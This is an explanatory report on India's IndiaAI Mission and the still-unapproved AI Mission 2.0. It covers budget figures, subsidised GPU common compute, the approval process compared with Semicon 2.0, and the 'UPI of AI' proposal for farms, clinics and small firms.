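# India's AI Mission 2.0

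## The first IndiaAI Mission, 2024 to 2026

AI Mission 2.0 is the planned second phase of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme for computing power, Indian AI models, data, skills and start-ups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it on 30 January 2026, less than two years into a first phase meant to last five.

The first phase began with a Cabinet decision on 7 March 2024. PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, lists the budget as ₹10,371.92 crore. A crore is 10 million, so this is about ₹103.7 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the programme through IndiaAI, a division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry. IndiaAI writes the tenders and picks the projects, while companies, universities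 and start-ups do most of the building. MeitY's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) presents this arrangement as a public-private partnership.

The decision came with the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The slogan combines two aims, building the technology at home and getting people to use it, and much of the later argument over public money is about which should come first.

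The ₹10,371.92 crore is an *outlay*, the total that the Cabinet approved for the programme over its whole life. Each year's budget grants part of it (the *budget estimate*), the government corrects that figure during the year (the *revised estimate*), and the accounts later show what the ministry spent (the *actual*). In a news story, the mission's "budget" can mean any of these four figures, which can differ widely. For the financial year from April 2024 to March 2025, the budget estimate was ₹551.75 crore (Agrawal, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, 2024) and the revised estimate was ₹173 crore (Outlook Business, *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*). The actual was ₹19.24 crore, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru.

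### The seven components

The Cabinet named the mission's seven components in March 2024. Agrawal noted that the government first disclosed how the money was split among them in December, when Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, answered a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. Prasada gave the upper house the same rupee figures on 20 December, with a line for overheads, in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

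| Component | ₹ crore | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute, the innovation centre and start-up financing together account for more than four-fifths of the mission's budget. The ministry allocated five times as much to overheads as to safe and trusted AI.

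The innovation centre exists to produce foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. The well-known chatbots all run on them. MeitY at first described the centre as an academic institution that would develop such models itself. In January 2025 the ministry instead invited proposals from start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs, and offered the winners grants, computing credits and equity investment. Some 506 proposals had come in by the end of April 2025. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 of them, as the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle some mix of text, images and speech, and eight are for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property. The component thus became a fund for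 other people's models, and *Transforming India with AI* (2025), published by the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, calls it "IndiaAI Foundation Models".

The datasets platform, AIKosh, went live in March 2025. It collects non-personal datasets from government and other sources, along with ready-made models, so that developers don't have to gather everything themselves. According to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions*, it scores the datasets and controls access by permission. It held 367 datasets in May 2025 and 7,541 in February 2026, with 273 models, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). Use has been modest by comparison, with 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, or between two and three downloads per user.

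Application development starts with a problem that a ministry or a state government wants solved. IndiaAI publishes the problem as a challenge and funds the best entries. The first challenge drew about 900 entries in fields like farming, health and disaster management. IndiaAI ran another with the home ministry's cybercrime centre to find tools for sorting complaints of online crime, and the winning teams built models that can process handwritten police reports, screenshots and recorded calls. By August 2026 the hackathons and challenges had led to 62 prototypes, and public bodies were using 20 solutions.

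FutureSkills offers fellowships to 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. It also sets up data and AI laboratories in smaller cities, where students take foundation courses. Just over 200 students had received a fellowship by July 2025, and 31 laboratories were open by the end of that year.

Start-up financing was meant to support young companies from first idea to growth. It has the third-largest allocation of the seven, at ₹1,942.5 crore. But the only result PIB listed for it at the end of 2025 was a programme to help ten Indian start-ups enter the European market, with the Paris start-up campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris.

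The last component, safe and trusted AI, funds research projects at universities and non-profits. IIT Jodhpur, for example, is working on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular material from a trained model without damaging the rest. The National Institute of Technology Raipur is studying bias in medical systems. There were eight projects in 2024 and thirteen by the end of 2025. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, is also part of this component.

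### How common compute works

The largest component needs a longer explanation, because its name and its headline figures suggest a government supercomputer, and it's mostly something else.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations at once, and most AI models are trained and run on GPUs. The mission grants and prices computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a week use 1,344 GPU-hours. Common compute is the pool of GPUs that Indian users can rent at a subsidised price through the government's portal.

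In August 2024 IndiaAI issued a tender inviting companies to apply for "empanelment", a place on its list of approved suppliers. Nineteen bid, ten passed the technical evaluation, and IndiaAI opened their financial bids in January 2025. Each company quoted an hourly price for each type of chip it could supply, with lower rates for longer rentals. The lowest bid for each chip, known as L1 in Indian tenders, sets its rate, and any other bidder who wants to supply that chip must match it (MeitY, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). Empanelment lasts 36 months and can be extended by another 12 if both sides agree.

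IndiaAI then kept the list open. Under the rules in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), new suppliers could apply every quarter if they bid at or below the existing L1 rate, so rates could fall but not rise. Some fell between January and May 2025, with the lowest on-demand price dropping from ₹210 to ₹168 an hour for one AMD MI300X chip and from ₹170 to ₹153 for one Nvidia H100 SXM.

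Users register through the portal, which opened in March 2025. It is open to researchers, students, start-ups, government bodies and MSMEs (micro, small and medium enterprises) that meet IndiaAI's eligibility rules for their group. A researcher needs an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 total citations, or a publication in a reputable AI journal. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in yearly revenue or ₹1 crore in funding.

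After an official has checked the documents, the user submits a project proposal with the technical approach, the expected impact and an estimate of the hardware needed. The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would use that much in about 26 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model or run a modest experiment, but not to train a large model. Bigger requests go to a committee. According to IndiaAI's timetable, the committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A team that misses the 25 January deadline by a day therefore waits until 10 March for an answer. Users have 30 days to start after approval.

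Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that this kind of subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one. Cheap computing is scarce, so somebody has to ration it, and applicants lose time in the process. The institution also objects that users owe nothing in return, so a team can train a model on subsidised chips with no duty to publish the model or the data.

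The mission pays up to 40 per cent of an approved project's computing cost, and the user pays the rest directly to the provider. MeitY gave the average L1 rate as ₹115 per GPU-hour in March 2025, which a 40 per cent subsidy would reduce to ₹69. The government advertises a rate of ₹65, which PIB calls nearly a third of the global average cost. This is presumably a later or rounded version of the same figure.

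Few users will pay exactly this average rate. Under the May 2025 price list in MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a user with the full subsidy would pay about ₹27 an hour for a small Nvidia L4, ₹92 for an H100 SXM and ₹194 for a B200, the most expensive single chip on the list.

Most of the reduction doesn't come from the subsidy at all, at least on the ministry's own figures. In January 2025 MeitY put the market price of an H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour and the lowest bid at ₹170. The full subsidy would take off a further ₹68. So competition between bidders accounted for ₹310 of the saving and public money for less than a quarter of that. (The comparison is with published prices, and large customers often get better terms than those. For Amazon's AI chips, on most rental terms, the bids came in only about 11 per cent below market.)

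Start-ups that build foundation models can have the whole cost of their computing covered, while those that only run models or build applications on them get a 40 per cent subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*. The same article reports that Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, was allocated 4,096 H100s belonging to Yotta Data Services, a private data-centre company. The project cost ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* describes a plan for the central government to receive a small stake in the company in return for its computing support.

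### Whose GPUs, and how many

As with Yotta, the providers typically buy, house and own the chips, while the government negotiates a price list and pays part of some users' bills. Business Standard counted 14 providers in October 2026, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, though the government had told the Lok Sabha in August that there were 15. The exception to private ownership is a machine that the government has ordered for its own data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi. ANI gives its capacity as about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second.

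The mission's target in March 2024 was 10,000 GPUs. The first round of bidding brought 18,417, by the ministry's later count, and the second added 15,916 in May 2025, bringing the total to 34,333. Telecom Live's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster* reported that a third round brought about 3,850 more. That takes the total to about 38,180. The official figure has since stayed at "more than 38 thousand", and Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* still gave that figure on the government's website in November 2026.

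The figure of 38,000 GPUs counts chips that companies have offered at the agreed price, whether or not they are installed or in use. It also counts every chip equally, although an L4 rents for about a seventh of the price of a B200 because it can do so much less. The third round's chips include 1,050 TPUs, which are processors that Google designed for AI work. PIB lists these in addition to the 38,000 GPUs, but the three rounds add up to 38,000 only if the TPUs are included.

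The arrangement began to change in the autumn of 2026. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) cites officials as saying that providers would be free to rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, because Indian demand was too weak to keep them profitable. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government also plans to buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. Under the new terms, the state takes on much of the risk of idle chips, which providers had previously carried.

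If the government bought every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years at the old average of ₹115 an hour, it would owe about ₹5,000 crore before users paid anything back, more than the first phase's entire compute allocation of ₹4,563 crore.

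## What was promised for AI Mission 2.0 and what has been approved

The autumn 2026 GPU tender belongs to the first phase. AI Mission 2.0 still had no approved budget on 6 December 2026, ten months after Vaishnaw announced it. Most of the public information about it comes from remarks he made at two events in January and February. Some reports gave a launch date based on the first of those remarks, though he probably didn't intend to set one.

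### The briefing of 30 January

Vaishnaw made the announcement at a press briefing ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference that New Delhi hosted in February. Rediff's *India AI Mission 2.0* (2026), which carries the news agency PTI's quotes, reports that he spoke of "more-or-less" closing the first part of the mission and said that in "another 5-6 months we should be going for the AI Mission 2". He also asked for ideas on what the government should do "on a much larger scale" the second time.

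*Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* (Athrady, 2026) reports a tidier version of the same remarks. In that version, the first phase ends in five to six months, "after which we should move to AI Mission 2.0". Consultations would begin soon, and the new phase would get significantly more money.

In Athrady's version, the first phase has five to six months left, and the second follows at an unstated date. PTI's wording can also mean that the second phase starts in five to six months, which would have been June or July 2026. Some reports read it that way and said the launch would come within five to six months. Athrady's version seems closer to what Vaishnaw meant, since he had not yet begun consulting anyone on what the programme should contain.

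Even promising an early end to the first phase was surprising, because it had until about March 2029 and most of its money was left. Takshashila Institution gives a revised estimate of ₹800 crore for 2025–26. Together with the small sum spent the year before, that is about 8 per cent of the outlay. Vaishnaw may have meant that the mission would soon meet its targets, as it already had for GPUs.

His other promises that day included AI infrastructure and course material for 500 universities, and he cited about $70 billion of investment already under way. It isn't clear from either account which phase would pay for the university plan.

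The Union Budget followed two days later and gave no sign of a larger second phase. It allocated ₹1,000 crore to the IndiaAI Mission for 2026–27, half of the previous year's budget estimate. The Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the budget speech, all about uses in areas such as governance, farming and education.

### The outline of 17 February

At the summit, Vaishnaw said AI Mission 2.0 would have a "huge focus on research and development, innovation, AI diffusion" and would build on the common compute of the first phase, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026). "Diffusion" here means getting people and organisations to use AI. The plans also include ready-made AI tools for MSMEs, an idea the government has compared to UPI, India's shared system for instant payments between banks and apps.

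Much of this continues the first phase, which also pays for research, models and computing. The biggest change is the emphasis on use. Application development received under 7 per cent of the first outlay, and a programme built around diffusion would presumably give it much more. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, likewise said at the summit that the purpose of shared infrastructure was to enable applications with real-world impact. He named education, healthcare and the courts as public services where AI could raise productivity.

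Vaishnaw's outline included no outlay and no date beyond "soon". Press coverage sometimes made the mission sound further along than it was. For example, the summary at the top of the Bizz Buzz article says he announced "the launch of AI Mission 2.0", but his own words were "I will be launching".

### What happened to the 20,000 GPUs

On the same day, Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs for common compute. News stories conflated this with AI Mission 2.0. The government added to the confusion by describing the expansion as the next phase of India's AI *strategy* (PIB, 2026), which is easy to mistake for the next phase of the mission. According to Bizz Buzz, however, the existing IndiaAI Mission would procure the GPUs, so the government didn't need a new programme or a new Cabinet decision to add them.

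The accounts also differ on the deadline. According to *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), from the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), another body under MeitY, the GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks". Bizz Buzz reported that the government expected to install them within six months, by mid-August. Both could be right if the ministry hoped to sign up suppliers within weeks and have the chips running by then.

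The fourth round of bidding was the obvious source of the GPUs. Nine companies passed its technical stage, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, and Yotta alone proposed to supply 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. But bidders warned that rising costs and short contracts would make investments on this scale hard to sustain.

By late April the round had reached a letter of intent, which signals that the buyer means to go ahead. Telecom Live's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports that the price of a B200 had fallen by 10 per cent, from ₹323 to ₹290.70 an hour. For a user with the full 40 per cent subsidy, that would cut the hourly cost from about ₹194 to ₹174. Executives at some of the qualifying companies doubted that such prices could last. They had reason to worry, because they would have to buy Nvidia's newest and most expensive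 chips and rent them out for less than before.

Official statements over the following months give no sign that the 20,000 GPUs arrived:

- **July.** Vaishnaw was still using the future tense. He assured industry leaders in Hyderabad on 11 July that India's computing capacity "will be augmented", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).
- **August.** ANI's report of the government's reply to the Lok Sabha, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, has nothing about 20,000 new GPUs. The six-month deadline passed on 17 August.
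- **October.** The pool still stood at "more than 38,000", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the government had issued a request for another 10,000. It would take 3,000 of these directly for its own use and open the other 7,000 to bidding.
- **November.** The Digital India website still gave the total as more than 38 thousand.

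The October article, however, mentions "nearly 15,000 GPUs onboarded in January", which would have brought the pool to about 53,000 before Vaishnaw made his promise. But in February the government was still giving the existing total as 38,000. The same article mentions a tender earlier in the year for *up to* 15,000 of the latest chips, so somebody most likely counted chips the government had asked for as chips it had received.

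The article also cites a government estimate that the total would probably exceed 50,000 GPUs once the next 10,000 were added. If the promised 20,000 had been added, the total would have passed 58,000 even before those 10,000. So the promised GPUs had not joined the pool by November, nine months after the promise, and the government was now asking for half as many. It is unclear what happened to the fourth round.

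Officials gave weak Indian demand as their reason for letting providers sell abroad, which Business Standard reports the industry had asked for. Weak demand may also explain the shortfall, since a supplier with idle chips has little reason to buy more. The five-year guarantee in the latest round addresses the bidders' complaint about short contracts.

Vaishnaw has confirmed the guarantee on the record, but in more cautious terms than the officials used. He spoke of guaranteeing use for "up to five years in phases", which would let the government commit to less than five years.

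He has also begun to talk about Indian-designed GPUs. In October he said that a roadmap was visible, at least for inference (running a trained model). Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported on 6 November that the government was finalising this roadmap. Even after the roadmap is finished, a working chip would take much longer, so the roadmap does not reduce the shortfall against the February promise.

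### How an Indian spending programme gets approved

A minister's announcement doesn't commit any money. The ministry has to write a proposal that sets out what the programme would do and what it would cost. A large proposal then goes to the Expenditure Finance Committee, a finance ministry body that examines the plan and its cost. If the committee clears it, the proposal goes to the Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, for final approval.

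Cabinet approval gives a programme its outlay, as it did for the first IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The yearly budgets then have to release the money, and the ministry has to invite bids or applications before anyone outside the government receives any of it.

Semicon 2.0, the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, went through all these steps in 2026. It supports chip factories and chip design, and is a good comparison because MeitY runs it too. The government also announced the two second phases within days of each other, though it announced Semicon 2.0 in the Union Budget and AI Mission 2.0 only at a press briefing.

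The committee approved ₹1.25 lakh crore (₹1.25 trillion) for Semicon 2.0, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). The first phase had received ₹76,000 crore (₹760 billion). No minister announced the committee's decision, and PTI's report in The Pioneer, *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026), relies on unnamed sources.

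The Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0 about two weeks later, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The exact outlay was ₹1,27,500 crore, slightly above the figure leaked from the committee and more than 12 times the outlay of the first IndiaAI Mission. It was the largest part of a ₹2,19,353 crore package of seven decisions reported in Free Press Journal's *Cabinet Approves ₹2.19 Lakh Crore Projects Including Semicon 2.0 And Mobile Scheme* (2026).

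| Step | Semicon 2.0 | AI Mission 2.0, at 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Union Budget, 1 February 2026 | Press briefing, 30 January 2026 |
| Expenditure Finance Committee | Approval reported 30 June | No approval reported |
| Cabinet | Approval on 15 July | No approval announced |
| Outlay | ₹1,27,500 crore | None |
| Applications | Open for three parts of the programme from 6 November | Not open |

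### The position in December 2026

On the public record, neither the committee nor the Cabinet has approved AI Mission 2.0. The evidence of non-approval is stronger for the Cabinet, because the government publicises Cabinet decisions and approval of a national AI programme would be hard to miss. After the 11 November meeting, for example, Hindustan Times' *Noida Metro extension to landmark museum project and more* (2026) listed decisions as modest as a ₹2,390 crore metro extension.

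The committee's decisions are less visible. News of its Semicon 2.0 decision came from unnamed sources, so it could in principle have cleared AI Mission 2.0 without anyone outside the government knowing. MeitY may also have an unpublished draft proposal. Neither a committee clearance nor a draft would amount to an approved programme, and the ₹20,000 crore fund for Indian frontier models discussed for the second phase isn't an approved outlay either.

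The first phase hasn't closed. Five to six months from the January briefing would have been the end of July at the latest, yet the government was still seeking GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission in October. On 26 November Krishnan launched a family of language and speech models from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams the mission chose to build foundation models, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Under Athrady's version of the timetable, the second phase was to start only after the first finished, so the first phase's delay alone would put the second behind schedule.

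The government has given no public reason for the delay. Underspending in the first phase may have contributed, though this is an inference. It's harder to persuade a finance ministry to pay for a "much larger" programme when most of the money for the current one is unspent. The approval procedure doesn't explain the delay, since the same ministry got a far more expensive programme through it in under six months.

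Approval would also not mean an immediate start. Semicon 2.0 took about two weeks to get from the committee to the Cabinet and nearly four months more to open for applications. If the committee had cleared AI Mission 2.0 on 6 December and the later steps took as long, applications would open in mid-April 2027. The first IndiaAI Mission was slower, opening its compute portal a full year after the Cabinet's decision.

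Meanwhile, Vaishnaw said in October that the government would draw up a list of approved start-ups and companies, and that only these could bid for AI projects from central and state government departments. This could bring listed firms public customers without any new subsidy, but it could also shut out newer firms not yet on the list.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw also promised to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

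## The government's case: shared computing and ready-made AI tools

AI Mission 2.0 has no approved proposal, so the best guide to what it would pay for is Vaishnaw and Krishnan's case for it. They want computing to be cheap and widely available, so that a few companies don't decide who may build AI. They also think most of India's gain will come from using AI on farms and in clinics, schools and small firms. Their critics would rather the government spend on Indian frontier models (those among the world's most capable) or on data, or leave infrastructure to private investors.

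### The argument for wide access

India can't outspend the leading AI companies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that five American companies will spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about 600 times the five-year budget the Cabinet approved for the first IndiaAI Mission.

Vaishnaw argues that India doesn't need to match them. In remarks from the February summit, Vaishnaw (2026) said that smaller, focused models could handle more than 90 per cent of uses at much lower cost. He expects the return on investment in AI to come from applications. If he's right, a country can get most of the benefit of AI without building the most expensive models.

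The 90 per cent figure looks like a rough estimate of the share of uses, and the remaining tenth could include some of the most valuable work, such as difficult programming or research. But the claim is plausible for uses such as crop advice or a shop's stock list.

The World Bank similarly recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI, then adapt it to local conditions, and build frontier systems only if they have the resources. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said such countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to NDTV's *Why India Has Less To Fear From AI* (2026). His point is slightly awkward for a government that set aside 44 per cent of the first phase's outlay for computing. But the World Bank also says that adapting AI takes some computing power, along with local-language data and people who know the local problems. That supports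 having a pool of chips to rent but doesn't establish how big it should be.

Government statements call this policy "democratising" AI. According to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026), this means giving people access to finished applications and also to the computing power, datasets and models they need to make their own. For example, a university team that wants to adapt a speech model to Santali, a language of eastern India, could get a few weeks on subsidised chips, recordings to train on and an existing model to start from.

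Private companies own nearly all of India's shared chips, so PIB slightly overstates the contrast between India and countries where a few corporations shape who gets to innovate because they hold the advanced infrastructure. Applicants in India still benefit from the government's published admission rules, whereas a private supplier can turn a customer away without giving a reason.

Vaishnaw has also said that India provides computing to "a very large section of the population". By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Most Indians will never rent a GPU, so they can benefit from cheap computing only through the tools that a few hundred teams build with it.

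Krishnan also said in October that using proprietary models risks sending Indian data abroad and letting the models learn from it, as webindia123's *PM has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026) reports. This is a good reason to run a hospital's or a court's AI on computers in India, but a weaker reason to insist on Indian models. Anyone can download an open foreign model such as Llama or Qwen and run it in India without sending data to its developer.

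### Tools for farms, clinics, schools and small firms

In November Vaishnaw said India was still focused on becoming the "application capital of the world", according to Rediff's *India's AI Ambition* (2026). Krishnan uses the phrase AI *solutions* capital. In July he argued that companies everywhere were slow to put AI to use, which gave India an opportunity (The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India's goal of becoming AI solutions capital*, 2026). He had in mind global capability centres, the offices in India where multinational companies do their own engineering, research and technical work.

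This is an export strategy and has little to do with farmers or village clinics. Multinationals can pay for their own chips and software but need skilled staff from India, so Krishnan spent much of the speech on training. The "capital" slogan therefore covers two different programmes, and Vaishnaw has promised the domestic one for AI Mission 2.0.

He calls it "AI kaa UPI", or the UPI of AI. NewsDrum reported from the February summit that the new phase would offer a "bouquet of solutions" that the government had tested for security and "on all possible parameters". Small firms would use them to raise productivity, rural doctors to improve care and teachers to improve lessons. Business Today's *AI Mission 2.0 To Launch 'AI Like UPI' Model* (2026) adds farmers to the list and says that people could use the tools freely and build on them.

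The next day Vaishnaw described a framework in which several AI models would run on a common structure, and said some of the tools would be free to a large part of the population, according to Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These descriptions could fit either a catalogue of strictly vetted tools, like an app store, or a technical standard that lets developers swap one model for another. The government could build both, but a catalogue mainly needs testers, while a standard needs companies to agree on how their systems connect. Vaishnaw has named the intended users but not the products, so a small manufacturer can't yet tell whether the bouquet would contain a bookkeeping assistant, a machine that spots faulty parts or a chatbot that writes advertisements.

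The government could build on existing tools. At the summit it published six casebooks describing more than 170 AI tools in use in health, farming, education and other fields, and public bodies already use some tools from the first phase's challenges. But being listed in a casebook doesn't show that a tool works. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

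### How UPI works

The comparison with UPI is appealing because UPI is probably India's most admired public technology. According to ANI's *Digital India 2.0* (2026), it handles about 242 billion payments a year worth ₹314 trillion, or about ₹1,300 each.

To pay for vegetables, a customer scans the shop's code with any UPI app, types the amount and enters a PIN. Her app sends the request through its partner bank to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates UPI. NPCI instructs her bank to debit her account and the shop's bank to credit the shop's account. Both sides see the result within seconds, and the banks settle what they owe each other later.

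Every bank and app follows the same rules, so a customer of one bank can pay a customer of any other. A UPI ID, which looks like an email address, replaces the account number and works from every app. Shops pay no fee on most payments, so even a tea stall loses nothing by accepting ₹10. The banks and apps absorb the cost, with some compensation from the government.

### Which parts carry over to AI

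UPI's shared rules carry over best to AI. IANS (2026) reported that the World Bank cites UPI as an example of a system in which it is easy to add or replace a provider without rebuilding the network. A common interface for AI could make it similarly easy to change suppliers. A clinic whose software used one company's speech model, for example, could switch to a better or cheaper one without buying new software. The interface would also limit the power of any single AI supplier, which is what the government says it wants.

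But unlike banks, which must all handle the same payment instruction in exactly the same way, two AI models can give different answers to the same question, and one may be wrong. The World Bank describes a British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients whose accuracy fell sharply on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. Another tool, for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics didn't match its training images. Switching models is therefore easy only if somebody has already tested the new one for the same job, in the same language and under similar conditions.

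That makes a central operator's work much harder. NPCI can check a bank's software against a fixed specification. An AI operator would need separate tests for crop advice in Odia and lesson plans in Tamil, and would have to repeat them whenever a developer changed the model. Vaishnaw replies that the government will test everything before offering it, and he points to the AI Safety Institute's work with universities on technical safeguards. Nobody can test a tool on "all possible parameters", though, and the government hasn't published the tests or named an operator. NPCI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia during the summit, but it was about AI for payments.

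A common identifier might help in some cases, for example by letting a farmer move her soil and crop records from one advice app to another, as she can keep her bank account when she changes payment apps. The government hasn't proposed one for AI Mission 2.0, and it would raise privacy questions that a payment address doesn't.

The free price is harder to copy. Passing on a payment message takes very little computing, whether the payment is ₹10 or ₹10,000. An AI model does fresh calculations for every answer, and a long conversation or a photograph takes far more of them than a short text question. Vaishnaw's small models would cost less to run, and the World Bank notes that prices for advanced models have also fallen considerably. But the total bill would still grow with use, so a free tool would need more funding as it became more popular.

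UPI also spread partly because each new user made it more useful to everyone else. A crop-advice tool is just as useful to a farmer whose neighbours have never heard of it, so making it free wouldn't set off the same kind of growth. A partial exception is that users can supply data that improves a tool, and Bhashini, the government's language-translation service, depends on this. Its head, Amitabh Nag, said on 3 December that once people see the benefit of a tool, Bhashini moves on to the next round of data collection (Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026)). But someone has to gather and check that data, whereas a payment network becomes more useful automatically as people join.

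UPI may matter more as a foundation for AI than as a template for it. A World Bank economist said in April that UPI and similar systems put India in a good position to use AI, according to Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). A shopkeeper who takes payments by phone already has a device, a connection and a digital record of sales that an AI tool can use.

### One farmer's question

A cotton farmer in Odisha might send a photograph of a diseased leaf through a messaging app and ask, in Odia, what to spray. The table shows who could do each job needed to answer the farmer under existing arrangements, and what the government would still have to decide.

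| Job | Who could do it | Not yet specified |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | A start-up or non-profit, funded through an IndiaAI challenge | Who picks the tools for the platform and who owns them |
| Test it in Odia | A public body or an independent laboratory | The pass mark and how often to retest |
| Host it | A common compute provider or a government data centre | Whether the platform's tools would have chips reserved for them |
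| Pay for queries | The state's agriculture department, with a central subsidy | Who pays the rest if the farmer pays nothing |
| Answer for mistakes | The builder, the host or the department | Who compensates the farmer for a ruined crop |

Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot for farmers' complaints, handled about 2.7 million queries in the 186 days after it gained more advanced AI, or about 14,500 a day. If one H100 chip could answer that many a day, the computing for each answer would cost roughly 25 paise (a quarter of a rupee) at the lowest price on the May 2025 list, ₹153 an hour.

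Even at that low price, answering one question a day from each of seven million farmers would cost about ₹65 crore a year. Over five years, this would use up nearly half of what the first phase set aside for all application development. The usual 40 per cent subsidy would still leave someone else to pay about ₹39 crore a year. Using the chip more fully would lower the cost per answer, while handling photographs and speech would raise it, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

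Mistakes are a harder problem. When a UPI payment fails, the banks' records show where the money went, and the Reserve Bank of India sets deadlines for returning it. If the chatbot recommends the wrong pesticide and the crop dies, the cause might be the model, a blurred photograph, a bad translation or the weather. Krishnan responds to such worries by saying that humans must always remain "in the loop".

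For farm advice, that could mean an agricultural officer checking each answer before it goes out. If each check took five minutes, Kisan e-Mitra's daily queries would occupy about 150 officers full-time. The service would then lose much of its advantage, since it handled nearly seven times as many queries as staff could have handled by hand. Having officers check only the risky answers, such as pesticide doses, would make more sense, but the tool would then have to identify them.

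Vaishnaw has promised rules on AI harms, but only after a consultation paper that is already overdue. Until the rules are in place, the farmer would have to rely on existing law, as would any start-up deciding whether to offer its tool to the platform.

### Do small firms use AI?

India's small and medium firms employ more than 230 million people, and the World Economic Forum's *Transforming Small Businesses* (2025) estimates that AI could create over $500 billion of value for them. The estimate covers potential value and doesn't predict how many firms will adopt AI.

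The most careful evidence on adoption comes from a World Bank survey of firms in India, five other developing countries and the United States. Interviewers telephoned 1,355 Indian firms in March and April 2026 (World Bank, 2026). Across the six developing countries, 17 per cent of firms with 5 to 19 workers had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 24 per cent of similar American firms. The gap was wider among larger firms, at 27 per cent compared with 51 per cent. The developing-country figures are averages that weight each country equally, so India's own rate may be higher or lower.

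The survey also leaves out the smallest businesses, since it covers only registered firms with at least five employees. ETV Bharat reported an IMF estimate that nearly three quarters of India's factories have fewer than five paid workers. A village carpenter or a one-woman tailoring shop, the kind of user Vaishnaw talks about, could not appear in the sample.

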